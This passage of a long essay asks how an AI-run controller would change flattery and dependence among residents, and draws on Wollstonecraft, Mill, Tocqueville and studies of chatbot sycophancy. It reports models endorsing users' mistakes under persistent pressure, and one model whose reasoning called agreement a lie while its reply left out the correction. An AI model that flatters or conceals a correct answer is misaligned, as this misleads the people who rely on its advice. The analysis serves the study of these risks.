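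This kind of software suits rules about plain facts, such as a child's age. Amodei thinks AI might go further, because it is the first technology able to make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He is writing about the law, and he says he does not mean that AI systems should literally replace judges. If he is right, a system could treat two widows alike even when their troubles matched no category on a form. But even if its judgements were perfectly repeatable, residents might be unable to predict them. The wife can read her husband's list, but residents might know only that the same record would always bring the same payment, without knowing which record to aim for.

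### How the controller's will gets back in

The husband in India can still amend the steward's list by letter. If the steward reports to him by every ship, and he changes the list whenever he dislikes what he reads, his wife has about as much reason to please him as when he was at home, though she will wait months for the result. The figure of 0.1 covered the steward's freedom to decide but not the husband's.

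Bovens and Zouridis found that in large Dutch agencies, too, officials who met the public lost their discretion and the people who designed the systems gained it. Public administration scholars call officials who deal directly with citizens "street-level bureaucrats". In their follow-up, Zouridis and colleagues say that the people who build and refine the systems have in a sense become the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". These engineers' discretion seems to have grown since 2000. The agencies' data analysts, whose work includes identifying which kinds of case count as risky, have even fewer rules to follow.

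Somebody also has to decide what the controller's aims mean. If people who do more for their neighbours are to get something extra, does singing in a choir count, or looking after one's own mother? An official in the old grants office could do one student a favour, but a designer who decides that choirs count might add 50 a month to the income of 200,000 singers, or ten million a month in total. The singers could easily afford to pay someone to lobby the designers. Ordinary residents might then do less ingratiating than they would under human officials, while a few representatives did it full-time.

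The aims may also stay fixed while the rules keep changing. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) distinguishes AI systems that automate routine decisions from those that optimise a policy. An optimising system would run large experiments on the population in real time and keep adjusting the policy to meet objectives that human policymakers had chosen. Residents would have no reliable list of rules, because last month's might already be out of date. They could still try to work out what the policymakers wanted and show that they wanted it too.

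AI systems also make it easier for a controller to act on a change of mind. A designer could spend an afternoon adding an instruction to cut off strikers' families. The controller could reward or punish whole categories of people without knowing any resident by name. The controller who disliked praise but rewarded loyalty gave residents an incentive of 32.4 to look loyal, and that incentive would be the same if an AI system made every payment.

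*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) points out that an official at a desk could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a rule inside a system means redesigning the system. So a resident in unusual trouble no longer has to beg an official for an exception, but she also loses the chance of getting one. In the Netherlands, people at the tax authorities still decide a tenth of returns, about 1.1 million a year, but fraud rules, not taxpayers, select which ones. A mistake in a tax decision can also affect a person's means-tested benefits, because the agencies that run those schemes take their income figures from the database that the decision feeds.

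A controller could restore mercy by letting human reviewers overrule the AI systems, but then residents would again have someone to flatter. The reviewers may have little real power, though. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, which found that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control. A reviewer may only make the system's answer look legitimate. If he agrees with the system 99 times in 100, residents gain little by flattering him and can expect little help from him.

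Sparks and Jayaram do not claim that automation is enough by itself. In their example, as Hamilton reports it, a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The bank's officials must be "under the equal influence of citizens", so that customers can challenge a decision and the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A government might meet this condition if voters could remove it and people could challenge its decisions in court. A controller that nobody could remove or overrule would not, and its AI systems would carry out its will, like the steward whose master writes by every ship.

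### A model that refuses its maker

A steward can also refuse an order out of conscience. Suppose the husband writes that his wife must leave the house because she has been visiting her sister, and the steward refuses to turn her out. The husband then has less power than his letters suggest, because he cannot get her removed.

Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to be able to refuse in this way because, like Hadshar, it worries that AI systems could replace the people whose refusal used to stop a coup. In January 2026 it published a constitution for them, which describes how it hopes they will think and behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them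 to account, and whether they are acting openly.

If a controller ran its payments through an AI model like this and told it to cut off everyone who had signed a petition, the AI might refuse. Residents who knew that would have less reason to hide their opinions. In the rough model, the controller would have less discretion, at least for the uses residents have most reason to fear.

However, Anthropic does not want Claude to resist being corrected. If the company itself were guilty of extreme misconduct, then under its constitution Claude should stop helping, but should not deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Anthropic's main reason is that training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, and people need to be able to fix that. This seems sensible, but it also means that an owner can retrain or replace a model that refuses, just as the husband can dismiss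 his steward. The refusal would then only delay the owner and perhaps cause a scandal. That may matter a lot in a country with working courts and newspapers, and much less elsewhere.

The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some that the company trains for specialised purposes, and it does not bind other developers. Even the models it covers might not refuse to help with ordinary favouritism, such as giving more money to towns that hold festivals for the controller, because this is far less extreme than a coup and a government could do it by passing a law.

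A developer also cannot be sure that the training has worked. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also from January 2026, describes getting AI systems to follow human instructions as "more an art than a science" and says that many things can go wrong. Teaching a model to disobey its maker in exactly the right cases is probably harder, and it is difficult to test because the real case might come up only once. Residents would be less sure still. They could read the constitution, but they would have little beyond the company's word that the model would act on it, and anyone who doubted this would go on being careful.

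A model that refused reliably would raise Barak's objection again, because its judgement, rather than a court's or a parliament's, would decide which of the controller's orders took effect. Residents might well prefer that to an unchecked controller, but their security would still depend on the good character of a model that ruled on their behalf, roughly as a wife's security depended on her husband's kindness.

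### How people act when software judges them

Even if nobody could interfere with the system, residents would know that it was assessing them and might behave differently as a result. Freelancers on online platforms are in a partly similar position, because software scores them and the score affects how much work they get. *Pacifying the Algorithm* (Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, 2021) found that freelancers on Upwork tried to avoid penalties before they had received any. They undercharged, kept a low profile, cut back their outreach and kept their emotions in check.

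For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying a freelancing platform with an opaque scoring method. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others did less on the platform. Their responses varied with how successful they were, how much they depended on the platform for work, and whether their scores had already fallen. Because the freelancers could not identify the platform's criteria, they could not align their conduct with them.

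These studies show people adapting to software, but not whether they would have adapted less to a human boss. Later experiments have made that comparison. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, participants were randomly assigned to be told that an AI would assess how they approached tasks, to be told that a person would, or to describe themselves with no mention of assessment. On a scale from 1 to 7, people described themselves as more analytical to the AI (5.85) than to the human (5.60), and the third group rated themselves lowest (5.42).

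The gaps are modest, but they could affect who gets a job. The participants answered the questions again at least four days later, often for a different kind of assessor. If an employer wanted people who scored above 6, then 27 percent would have qualified when an AI assessed them but not when a human did.

The researchers had not told participants what the AI would favour, so the participants were guessing. Most people seem to assume that machines favour analysis over feeling, and in other studies the researchers changed that assumption. Participants applying to join a real research pool ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers first asked some of them to write down a reason why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. This group ranked the intuitive qualities higher than people facing a human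 judge did. In a further study, some participants learned that an AI would handle the early rounds and a human would make the final decision. They leaned towards the analytical qualities less than people judged only by an algorithm, but more than people judged only by a human.

So replacing officials with software does not make people describe themselves frankly. But Goergen and colleagues mainly measured the one quality people associate with machines, and participants facing a human may have exaggerated their warmth instead. There is a hint of this in the exploratory results, where people facing an AI emphasized ethical and social considerations less than people facing a human did.

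Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied work instead of self-description. They recruited 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures. Half expected ChatGPT to grade the captions and half expected a graduate student to do it. A caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture earned a dollar. People writing for ChatGPT wrote more (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds, against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, against 10.4 percent for people writing for a student, which suggests that they had outside help, some of it probably from AI.

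When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both human and AI graders gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT. Adjusting for length is debatable, because the choice of judge was part of what made the captions longer. Without the adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT.

The researchers also asked people how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. The answers averaged 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. People apparently care a little less about a high score from a machine, which would make ingratiation somewhat less affectionate. But 4.09 is still high, given that most of them would never deal with the program again.

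Whether any of this adaptation counts as ingratiation depends on what people are trying to do. A freelancer who answers messages within a day because the platform has announced that it counts quick replies is following a known rule and does not have to pretend. An applicant who calls himself analytical because he thinks machines like analytical people comes closer to ingratiation. He guesses at a judge's taste and describes himself to suit it, much as a wife might claim to love sermons because her husband does. But he flatters nobody, and he pretends only on the application form.

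Publishing the criteria would turn much of the second sort of conduct into the first, if the system measured what people did rather than what they said about themselves. Rahman's freelancers could not have followed the rules however willing they were, and Bucher and colleagues' freelancers were cautious partly because they did not know what might count against them.

None of these studies can show what would happen to people who lived under such judgement all the time. An AI controller's systems might score how residents treated their neighbours every day, and mothers might teach their daughters that kindness earned 50 a month. Residents would probably become kinder, and after a while it might be hard for anyone, including them, to say why. This need not be bad for their characters, since a habit of kindness could outlast its reward, as Wollstonecraft thought the habit of pleasing did. But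 the system would reward only kindness that left a record, so residents who wanted the money would learn to help their neighbours where it would be recorded.

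## What if the AI systems themselves flatter people, or reward being flattered?

The AI system that sets a resident's payment could also be the one she talks to in the evening. Flattery might then run from the AI to the residents, from the AI to the controller, or from the residents to the AI. A resident who flatters the AI resembles a wife who flattered her husband. But husbands also flattered their wives, as the AI might flatter residents, and Wollstonecraft thought that this degraded the wives.

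Researchers call an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. It differs from ingratiation because a chatbot's user has no pension or household to offer it. The tendency comes from training. In that respect, a flattering chatbot is less like a scheming wife than like the girl Mill describes, whose elders raised her to please long before she had a husband to gain anything from.

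### How AI systems learn to flatter

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second AI system, the preference model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answer a person would pick. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If people pick the agreeable answer slightly more often, the preference model will score agreement slightly higher, and the chatbot will learn to agree.

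Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found signs of flattery in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and were harsher about it when the user claimed to dislike it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. In 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on human preferences, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people had picked. The effect was modest, since no single feature of an answer changed its chances of being picked by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

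Agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded whether users' claims were right as well as how far the chatbots agreed with them. They used three sets of people's choices between two answers: Anthropic's set, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and choices by raters from five countries. Often the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people picked the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in each of the first two sets and about 52 percent in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user was wrong about a moral question or a quarrel, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by a clear margin, while the raters from five countries leaned slightly the other way. How much a chatbot learns to flatter therefore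 probably depends on whose choices the company uses to train it.

Even a small preference can have a large effect. If two answers are otherwise equally good and the preference model scores the agreeable one a little higher, training will push the chatbot towards the agreeable one every time, not 59 percent of the time, unless something else counteracts it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within days admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the new version was "overly flattering or agreeable". The model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy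 in check. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response and released the update.

Newer models do better on some measures than on others. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an Anthropic audit that scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77. Both scores are low, but Anthropic was assessing its own models.

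In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) set models the harder task of holding to a correct position while a user kept insisting on a mistake. Another AI played the user for up to 25 rounds. The user had a fact wrong on 100 questions and took a stereotype for granted on another 100. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model ended up endorsing the mistake.

| Model | Wrong fact, 5 rounds | Wrong fact, 25 rounds | Stereotype, 5 rounds | Stereotype, 25 rounds |
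|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for facts include between two and eight questions per model that the model didn't answer correctly at first. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, although a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Few people will argue with a chatbot for 25 rounds about a fact, but a model can score well on unprompted praise and still give way to someone who keeps arguing.

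### What flattering advice does to people

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues ran the best-known experiments on people who receive this flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. An expanded version, published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants.

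The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either backed or faulted them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with an AI that the researchers had set up to flatter or criticise them. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how far the ratings of flattered and criticised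 participants differed.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past quarrel, in live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair was lower by 28, 21 and 10 percent in relative terms. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received flattery.

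These are large effects for a single conversation, but it is hard to say how much flattery contributed to them. The study had no neutral advice for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The difference may therefore owe as much to criticism making people more conciliatory as to flattery making them less so. In the live chat, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, and some may have had good reason to feel in the right. People who say they will apologise also do not always do it.

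The evidence on reliance is weaker. Flattered participants rated the advice 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. These are ratings and stated intentions after one sitting, so the phrase "promotes dependence" in the paper's title goes beyond what the experiments measured.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions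 made no significant difference. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

Wollstonecraft and Mill were concerned with dependence on another person's power, which is different from emotional dependence. A person could be very attached to a chatbot that runs on her own computer without that making her anyone's dependant. If somebody else controls the chatbot, her attachment also makes her dependent on them.

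### Handkerchiefs and doors

In the fourth chapter of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Wollstonecraft complains about the "trivial attentions" that men think it manly to show women. She can hardly keep from laughing when a man rushes to pick up a handkerchief or shut a door for a lady who could have done it herself with a step or two. She observes that a man who bows to an inferior gives up nothing, so his apparent homage only confirms his superiority.

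In response, she writes, many women cling to their protectors at the frown of an old cow or the jump of a mouse, and she hints that some are pretending. Their charms let them exercise what she calls "a short-lived tyranny", while the men keep control of the money and the law. So flattery ran both ways in these marriages. The husband flattered his wife's weakness, which gave her a reason to display more of it, and neither was being straightforward.

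A flattering AI assistant could treat residents with gallantry on the controller's behalf. It might agree with a resident that her sister had been rude, that her poems were good and that her boss never deserved her, while she had no say in her income. Like gallantry, this deference would extend only to small matters. It might also make her slower to resent her position, since someone whose opinions are treated with respect all day may not notice that they have no effect. None of the experiments tested this.

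The gallant who flatters women enjoys his own condescension. A controller might never have asked for a flattering assistant, and might even dislike the flattery, as OpenAI disliked its April update. In that case the flattery would come from the residents' own ratings. It would express nobody's sense of superiority, so Wollstonecraft's word "insultingly" would not fit it, but it could affect the residents in the same way.

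Those effects look more like a husband's faults than a wife's. Wollstonecraft and Mill thought that husbands became vain and deaf to their duties when the people around them always gave way, and Cheng's participants moved a little in that direction after a single conversation. A resident could come to behave like a dependent wife towards the controller and like such a husband towards her own sister. This would also matter politically, because residents who want to bargain with a controller must first settle quarrels among themselves. In the live chat, flattery lowered participants' willingness to settle a quarrel by half a point out of seven. That loss is small if it fades by the next morning but serious if it accumulates over years, and a single session cannot show which happens.

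### A companion that someone else can change

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) notes that users have reported friendships, mentorships and romantic partnerships with chatbots. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes research on Replika, an app that its makers market as a "friend who always listens".

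Companions like these seem to offer the intimacy that ten million people cannot have with one controller, but only on the resident's side. She would have someone to be fond of, who knew that she was grieving or slept badly. If the companion passed this on, the controller would know it too, but would be no fonder of her.

A companion that reported to the controller would also let the controller monitor people at home, where the subject of a distant monarch could say what he liked. A resident who knew about the reporting would have to be careful in front of her companion, as the wife was in front of her husband. A resident who did not know would speak freely and be less safe as a result.

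The controller could also change the companion quickly. OpenAI finished releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on a Friday, altered the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began returning everyone to the old version, which took about a day. Most users were probably better off for this repair, but a company that can remove flattery in a few days could as easily make its model tend to speak well of the company. The companion could do this without saying anything false, for example by mentioning the new hospital often and the waiting list only when asked.

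Attachment gives the controller something else to take away. If a resident has savings of her own, her stake might be 50, and with discretion at 0.9, visibility at 1 and responsiveness at 0.5 her incentive to ingratiate is 22.5. Suppose that she has talked to the same companion every night for ten years, and that losing it would be worth another 30 to her. The incentive then rises to 36:

80 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 36

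English law gave husbands similar power over their wives by letting them keep the children if a wife left. An AI companion is not a child, but in both cases the party a person might want to defy controls something she loves.

Customers have some protection against this because they can take their subscriptions elsewhere. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. People who depended on one controller for both their income and their AI companions could only appeal to its goodwill.

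Richard Sherwin, an emeritus professor of law, argued in the *Taipei Times* in December 2025 that firms use AI to keep people online and looking at advertisements, and will supply flattery if that holds their attention. He names no firm that designed flattery for this purpose, and OpenAI withdrew an update that its trial users had liked. But his question about whose interests the system serves matters even if the firms' motives are good. Whoever can alter a companion can use a person's attachment to it, even if they have not done so yet. If the companion ran on the resident's own computer and the controller could neither read nor alter it, it would serve her, although it might flatter her just as much.

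### A courtier who wants nothing

A controller who ignores praise from people because he knows they want something might still accept it from a machine. An AI adviser has no relatives to promote, so its agreement looks like an independent opinion. It would not need to disguise its flattery as candour, as Ateius Capito had to when he flattered Tiberius.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues labelled advice as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the adviser less and rated the same advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but flattery shifted their judgement of the quarrel by about as much in both cases. The shift was larger among those who thought the adviser objective, and participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Wariness about the source did not protect these participants, who were ordinary Americans thinking about quarrels.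 A ruler with a staff might be warier than they were, but a controller who thought his adviser had no motives would not be wary.

Whether an AI adviser would behave like a courtier depends partly on whether it recognises that the claims it agrees with are false, and sometimes it seems to. Tang and colleagues studied the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed, depending on the model, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model abandoned it in its reply. One simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, when the sensors detect metal. DeepSeek V4 Pro held out until the twelfth round and then agreed. Its reasoning had identified agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

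Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the model chooses to please the user may be too strong. A model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer, and training could have taught it to concede in long disputes without giving it anything like a wish to please. The difference hardly matters to the controller, since either way his adviser had the right answer and gave him the wrong one.

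A controller's situation would bring out this behaviour more than most. He can keep insisting as long as he likes, because nobody will tell him to stop, and his AI advisers would have years of records about him. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was with a different user, whereas long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. These were short tests with invented users, but they suggest that an AI adviser with a lot of information about its master will tend to agree with him more than a new one would.

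The controller could also select for flattery without meaning to. Suppose he replaces his AI adviser now and then, each time trying two candidates and keeping the one whose advice seems sounder. Advice that agrees with him will often seem sounder. If he picks the more agreeable candidate 59 percent of the time, in 20 choices he will move towards agreement about 12 times and away from it about eight. Each choice would look reasonable to him, as the decision to release the April update did to OpenAI.

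A controller whose AI systems flatter him could still find out the truth. Seth Herd thought that a secure ruler could get it by asking, and asking does help somewhat. When Sharma and colleagues gave a preference model a dialogue in which a person explicitly asked for truthful answers, it selected more truthful ones. The controller could also use their test for biased feedback by submitting the same plan twice, once as his own and once as a rival's, and comparing the replies. Or he could have a clerk ask the question without saying who wanted to know. No Roman emperor could have done this with senators, who would have remembered the first plan and recognised the clerk.

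A controller who wanted frank advisers could probably have franker ones than any earlier ruler. But one who only thought he wanted frankness could end up with advisers trained to agree with him. Tiberius could intimidate the Senate, but he could not make a senator sincerely unable to disagree with him. An AI controller could do this by retraining an adviser he found tiresome, and afterwards nobody in the room would remember its objection.

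### Pleasing the machine

Robert Sparrow expected people to pander to an AI ruler. Residents could also pander to an AI that judged them for a human controller, though whether this worked would depend on how the AI made its judgments.

There is some evidence that well-meant instructions can make AI judges favour agreeableness. Companies now use AI systems as well as people to score answers during training, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how the instructions given to such a judge affect the result. They searched a list of 3,602 values for those most likely to make an AI judge prefer excessive agreement, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down some of these values. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage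 points more often when the instructions emphasised the values than when they played them down. When the researchers picked values at random, the effect went in both directions, so AI judges do not favour agreement in general.

The judge in that experiment was rewarding agreement with a user, not praise for itself. Payments could work in a similar way. If a controller told its systems to reward people who contribute to social harmony, the systems might pay a little more to a resident who gets on with everybody than to one who keeps reporting faulty wiring in her building, even if neither had ever complimented the AI. Residents would learn to be agreeable to everyone, which is close to the meekness Mill thought men had taught girls. It would also be difficult to complain about this, since the systems could treat the complaint itself as a breach of harmony.

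An AI judge might also favour submissions that sound like its own prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. A judge with this ability could reward machine-written applications, mark them down or ignore the difference. The caption experiment by Almog and colleagues is weak evidence against a general preference for machine prose, because the group that pasted in more text did no better with the AI graders at equal length. If a judge did have that preference, residents would have a reason to stop writing in their own words to the party that mattered most to them. This would hardly be servility, but they would lose one way of making themselves known.

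The results on persistence suggest that a judge might also reward stubbornness, by eventually giving way to anyone who keeps arguing. A resident who has learned to appeal four times is wheedling rather than grovelling, and Wollstonecraft would have disapproved of both. However, Tang and colleagues tested chatbots in conversation, not systems that decide claims. A controller could also prevent the problem by giving residents no chance to argue, which would protect the budget but harm people with a good case.

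In the rough model of the incentive to ingratiate, a judge's weakness for agreeable people is its responsiveness. If an AI system decides payments largely by its own judgement, with responsiveness at 0.3, a resident with a stake of 90 has an incentive of 24.3:

90 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.3 = 24.3

If the designers notice and reduce responsiveness to 0.05, the incentive falls to 4.05 for ten million people at once. No reformer could have changed husbands' responsiveness all at once like this. But a single judge would also speed up the flattery inflation that Márquez describes, because everyone could, within a week, adopt whatever tone it rewarded.

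It is less clear that flattering a machine damages a person's character. Wollstonecraft's paid companion had to look cheerful for a woman who could enjoy making her do it. A resident who puts a friendly sentence into an application does not humiliate herself in front of anyone, and may see it as no different from filling in her date of birth. This holds as long as she can close the application and go home. If the same AI system judged her applications and was also her companion at home, she would be living with an observer that affected her income, that she was fond of, and that flattered her in return. A controller could avoid reproducing this part of the Georgian marriage by keeping the two systems separate and barring the companion from passing on any information.

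## If no one flatters anyone, is the dependence still harmful or wrong?

An AI controller could remove most reasons for flattery. It could pay everyone by a published formula, stop companion chatbots from passing on what residents tell them, and train its systems to ignore compliments. Residents would then have little to gain by cunning, but they would still depend on the controller for nearly everything. Mill thought people in this position would deteriorate even under a wise and well-meaning ruler. Philip Pettit thinks they would be unfree even if they did not deteriorate.

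### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), published eight years before *The Subjection of Women*, Mill attacks the saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were certain to be good. He grants his opponents just courts, light taxes and able officials, but points out how large a concession this is. A good despot would also have to be "all-seeing", with accurate knowledge of every district, though he has only the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer. Otherwise he would have to be excellent at choosing honest deputies and the much rarer people fit to supervise them.

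AI systems could make this part of the fantasy fairly realistic, because they could read and act on every district's records. But Mill supposes, for the sake of argument, that the despot has overcome the difficulty of overseeing so much, and asks what would become of "a mentally passive people" whose affairs one superhuman mind managed.

Mill argues that few people take the trouble to think hard about something unless they expect some practical use to come of it. A despot's subjects can at most make suggestions about public affairs, and only those with an established reputation can hope that anyone in charge will listen. So most subjects stop thinking about such matters, and what they still know is like the knowledge of a craft held by someone who has never handled a tool. Their feelings shrink as well, because "the food of feeling is action", and a person with nothing to do for his country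 will not care for it. Even religion narrows to each believer's concern for his own salvation. Eventually nearly everyone's energy goes into material comfort and, once they have that, into amusement.

Suppose a town has a weak bridge. If the residents have to decide whether to repair it, some will learn about flood levels, read the engineer's report and argue with neighbours who would rather spend the money on the school. If the controller's systems repair it overnight, the town gets a better bridge sooner, but nobody learns anything. One repair makes no difference to anybody's character, but Mill is describing people who spend their whole lives with somebody else managing all their public affairs.

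This is disuse of faculties, and it can happen without any of the conditions that produce flattery. The despot can be a stranger who never notices any particular subject, doesn't care for praise and has bound himself to a formula he can't change. Mill was writing about nations from the start, so this argument doesn't have to be extended from a household to a population.

Mill even thinks that a good despotism does more damage than a bad one, at least in a country "at all advanced in civilisation", because it weakens people's energies more. He says that nearly two generations of "mild slavery" under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. The servile Senate that Tacitus describes fits this, but decades of civil war before Augustus might also have taught the Romans to put up with a lot for the sake of peace. The rest of Mill's evidence for national decline is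 weaker and relies on a stereotype of stagnant "Oriental" peoples.

Still, the Roman example points to a real danger. A kind AI controller might die, sell the company or lose an internal struggle, and the successor might be cruel. Residents who had left everything to the first controller for forty years would have no organisations of their own, no experience of opposing anyone, and perhaps no clear idea of how the system that fed them worked.

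### Tocqueville's guardians

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar argument before Mill, in *Democracy in America* (1840). The Roman emperors, he writes, had immense power and used it violently, but against few people. They could not control most of daily life, partly because they lacked the information and administrative machinery. He feared that modern democracies would produce a wider and milder form of control, which would "degrade men without tormenting them". He could find no good name for it, since the rulers would be guardians rather than tyrants.

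Such a power would provide for people's security, arrange their pleasures, direct their work and divide their inheritances. It would resemble a parent, except that it would try to keep its subjects children instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would seldom force anybody to do anything, but its small, complicated, uniform rules would govern so much of life that even energetic people would give up trying to do things their own way.

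Mill worries most about great public questions, but Tocqueville thinks losing freedom in "the minor details of life" is especially dangerous, because subjection in small things affects everyone every day, while a rare command on a grave matter burdens only a few. He would sooner give up freedom in great things, if he could be sure of keeping it in small ones. For the same reason, he doubts that elections are much of a cure. Voters leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, and people who never manage their own affairs will choose badly. Still, he thinks an elected guardian is far better than one who answers to nobody, and that obeying it is less degrading.

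Mill would be more alarmed by an AI controller that decided everything about defence, taxes and research but left residents to run their households, clubs and towns. Tocqueville would be more alarmed by one that held free elections every four years while its software planned everyone's meals, journeys, work and friendships.

### Could people stay active anyway?

Mill admits that his despot's subjects would not become stupid. They would still manage their own families and trades, which would draw out some ability "within a certain narrow range of ideas". There could be scientists, trained officials and capable soldiers. He treats all this as a remnant, but for many people family and work are most of life. These can keep people's minds active without politics. A nurse who has never voted, for example, may use her judgement all day and care a great deal about her patients.

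Mill's claim about motive also looks too strong. One vote almost never decides an election with ten million voters, yet many people follow politics closely. People still study chess seriously, decades after computers became better at it than any human. Mill allows for such people but thinks they are only "a few minds in a generation".

Vienna in the early nineteenth century is a rough test. From 1815 to 1848 the Austrian government censored the press and kept most of its subjects out of politics. Middle-class families put their energy into furniture and domestic music-making, much like the "amusement and ornamentation" of private life that Mill predicted. But in March 1848 an uprising in which students took a leading part drove the chancellor, Metternich, from office. More than thirty years of exclusion had not stopped these people from wanting a voice. The students' prominence also supports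 Mill's claim that any real education eventually makes people demand control over their own actions. The test is a poor one, though, because the regime relied on police spies as well as kindness, and the Viennese still had to earn their living.

Mill took it for granted that each family would have to see to its own daily business, but an AI controller's residents might not have to, because AI assistants could do much of it. Even if nobody forbade residents to do things for themselves, they could let the assistant choose the food, handle a quarrel with the school and write to a bereaved aunt. But a woman who owned her assistant outright and depended on nobody might become just as idle, so that part of the harm comes from convenience rather than dependence. The controller is responsible for the rest of the harm, which occurs when it keeps decisions that residents would like to take back.

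The controller could choose to leave some decisions to citizens. Tocqueville recommended giving part of the administration to temporary bodies of private citizens, and he valued associations because a government cannot easily coerce them. Suppose a controller gave every town 1,000 a year per resident to spend as it chose, so that a town of 5,000 people had five million to argue about. This would exercise residents' judgement only if the controller let bad decisions stand. If its systems quietly replaced the town's plan whenever theirs was better, people would soon stop coming to meetings. An AI adviser could still tell the town which bridge design was safest. Residents would still have other questions to decide, such as whether they would rather have a swimming pool or a library, on which the adviser has no special authority.

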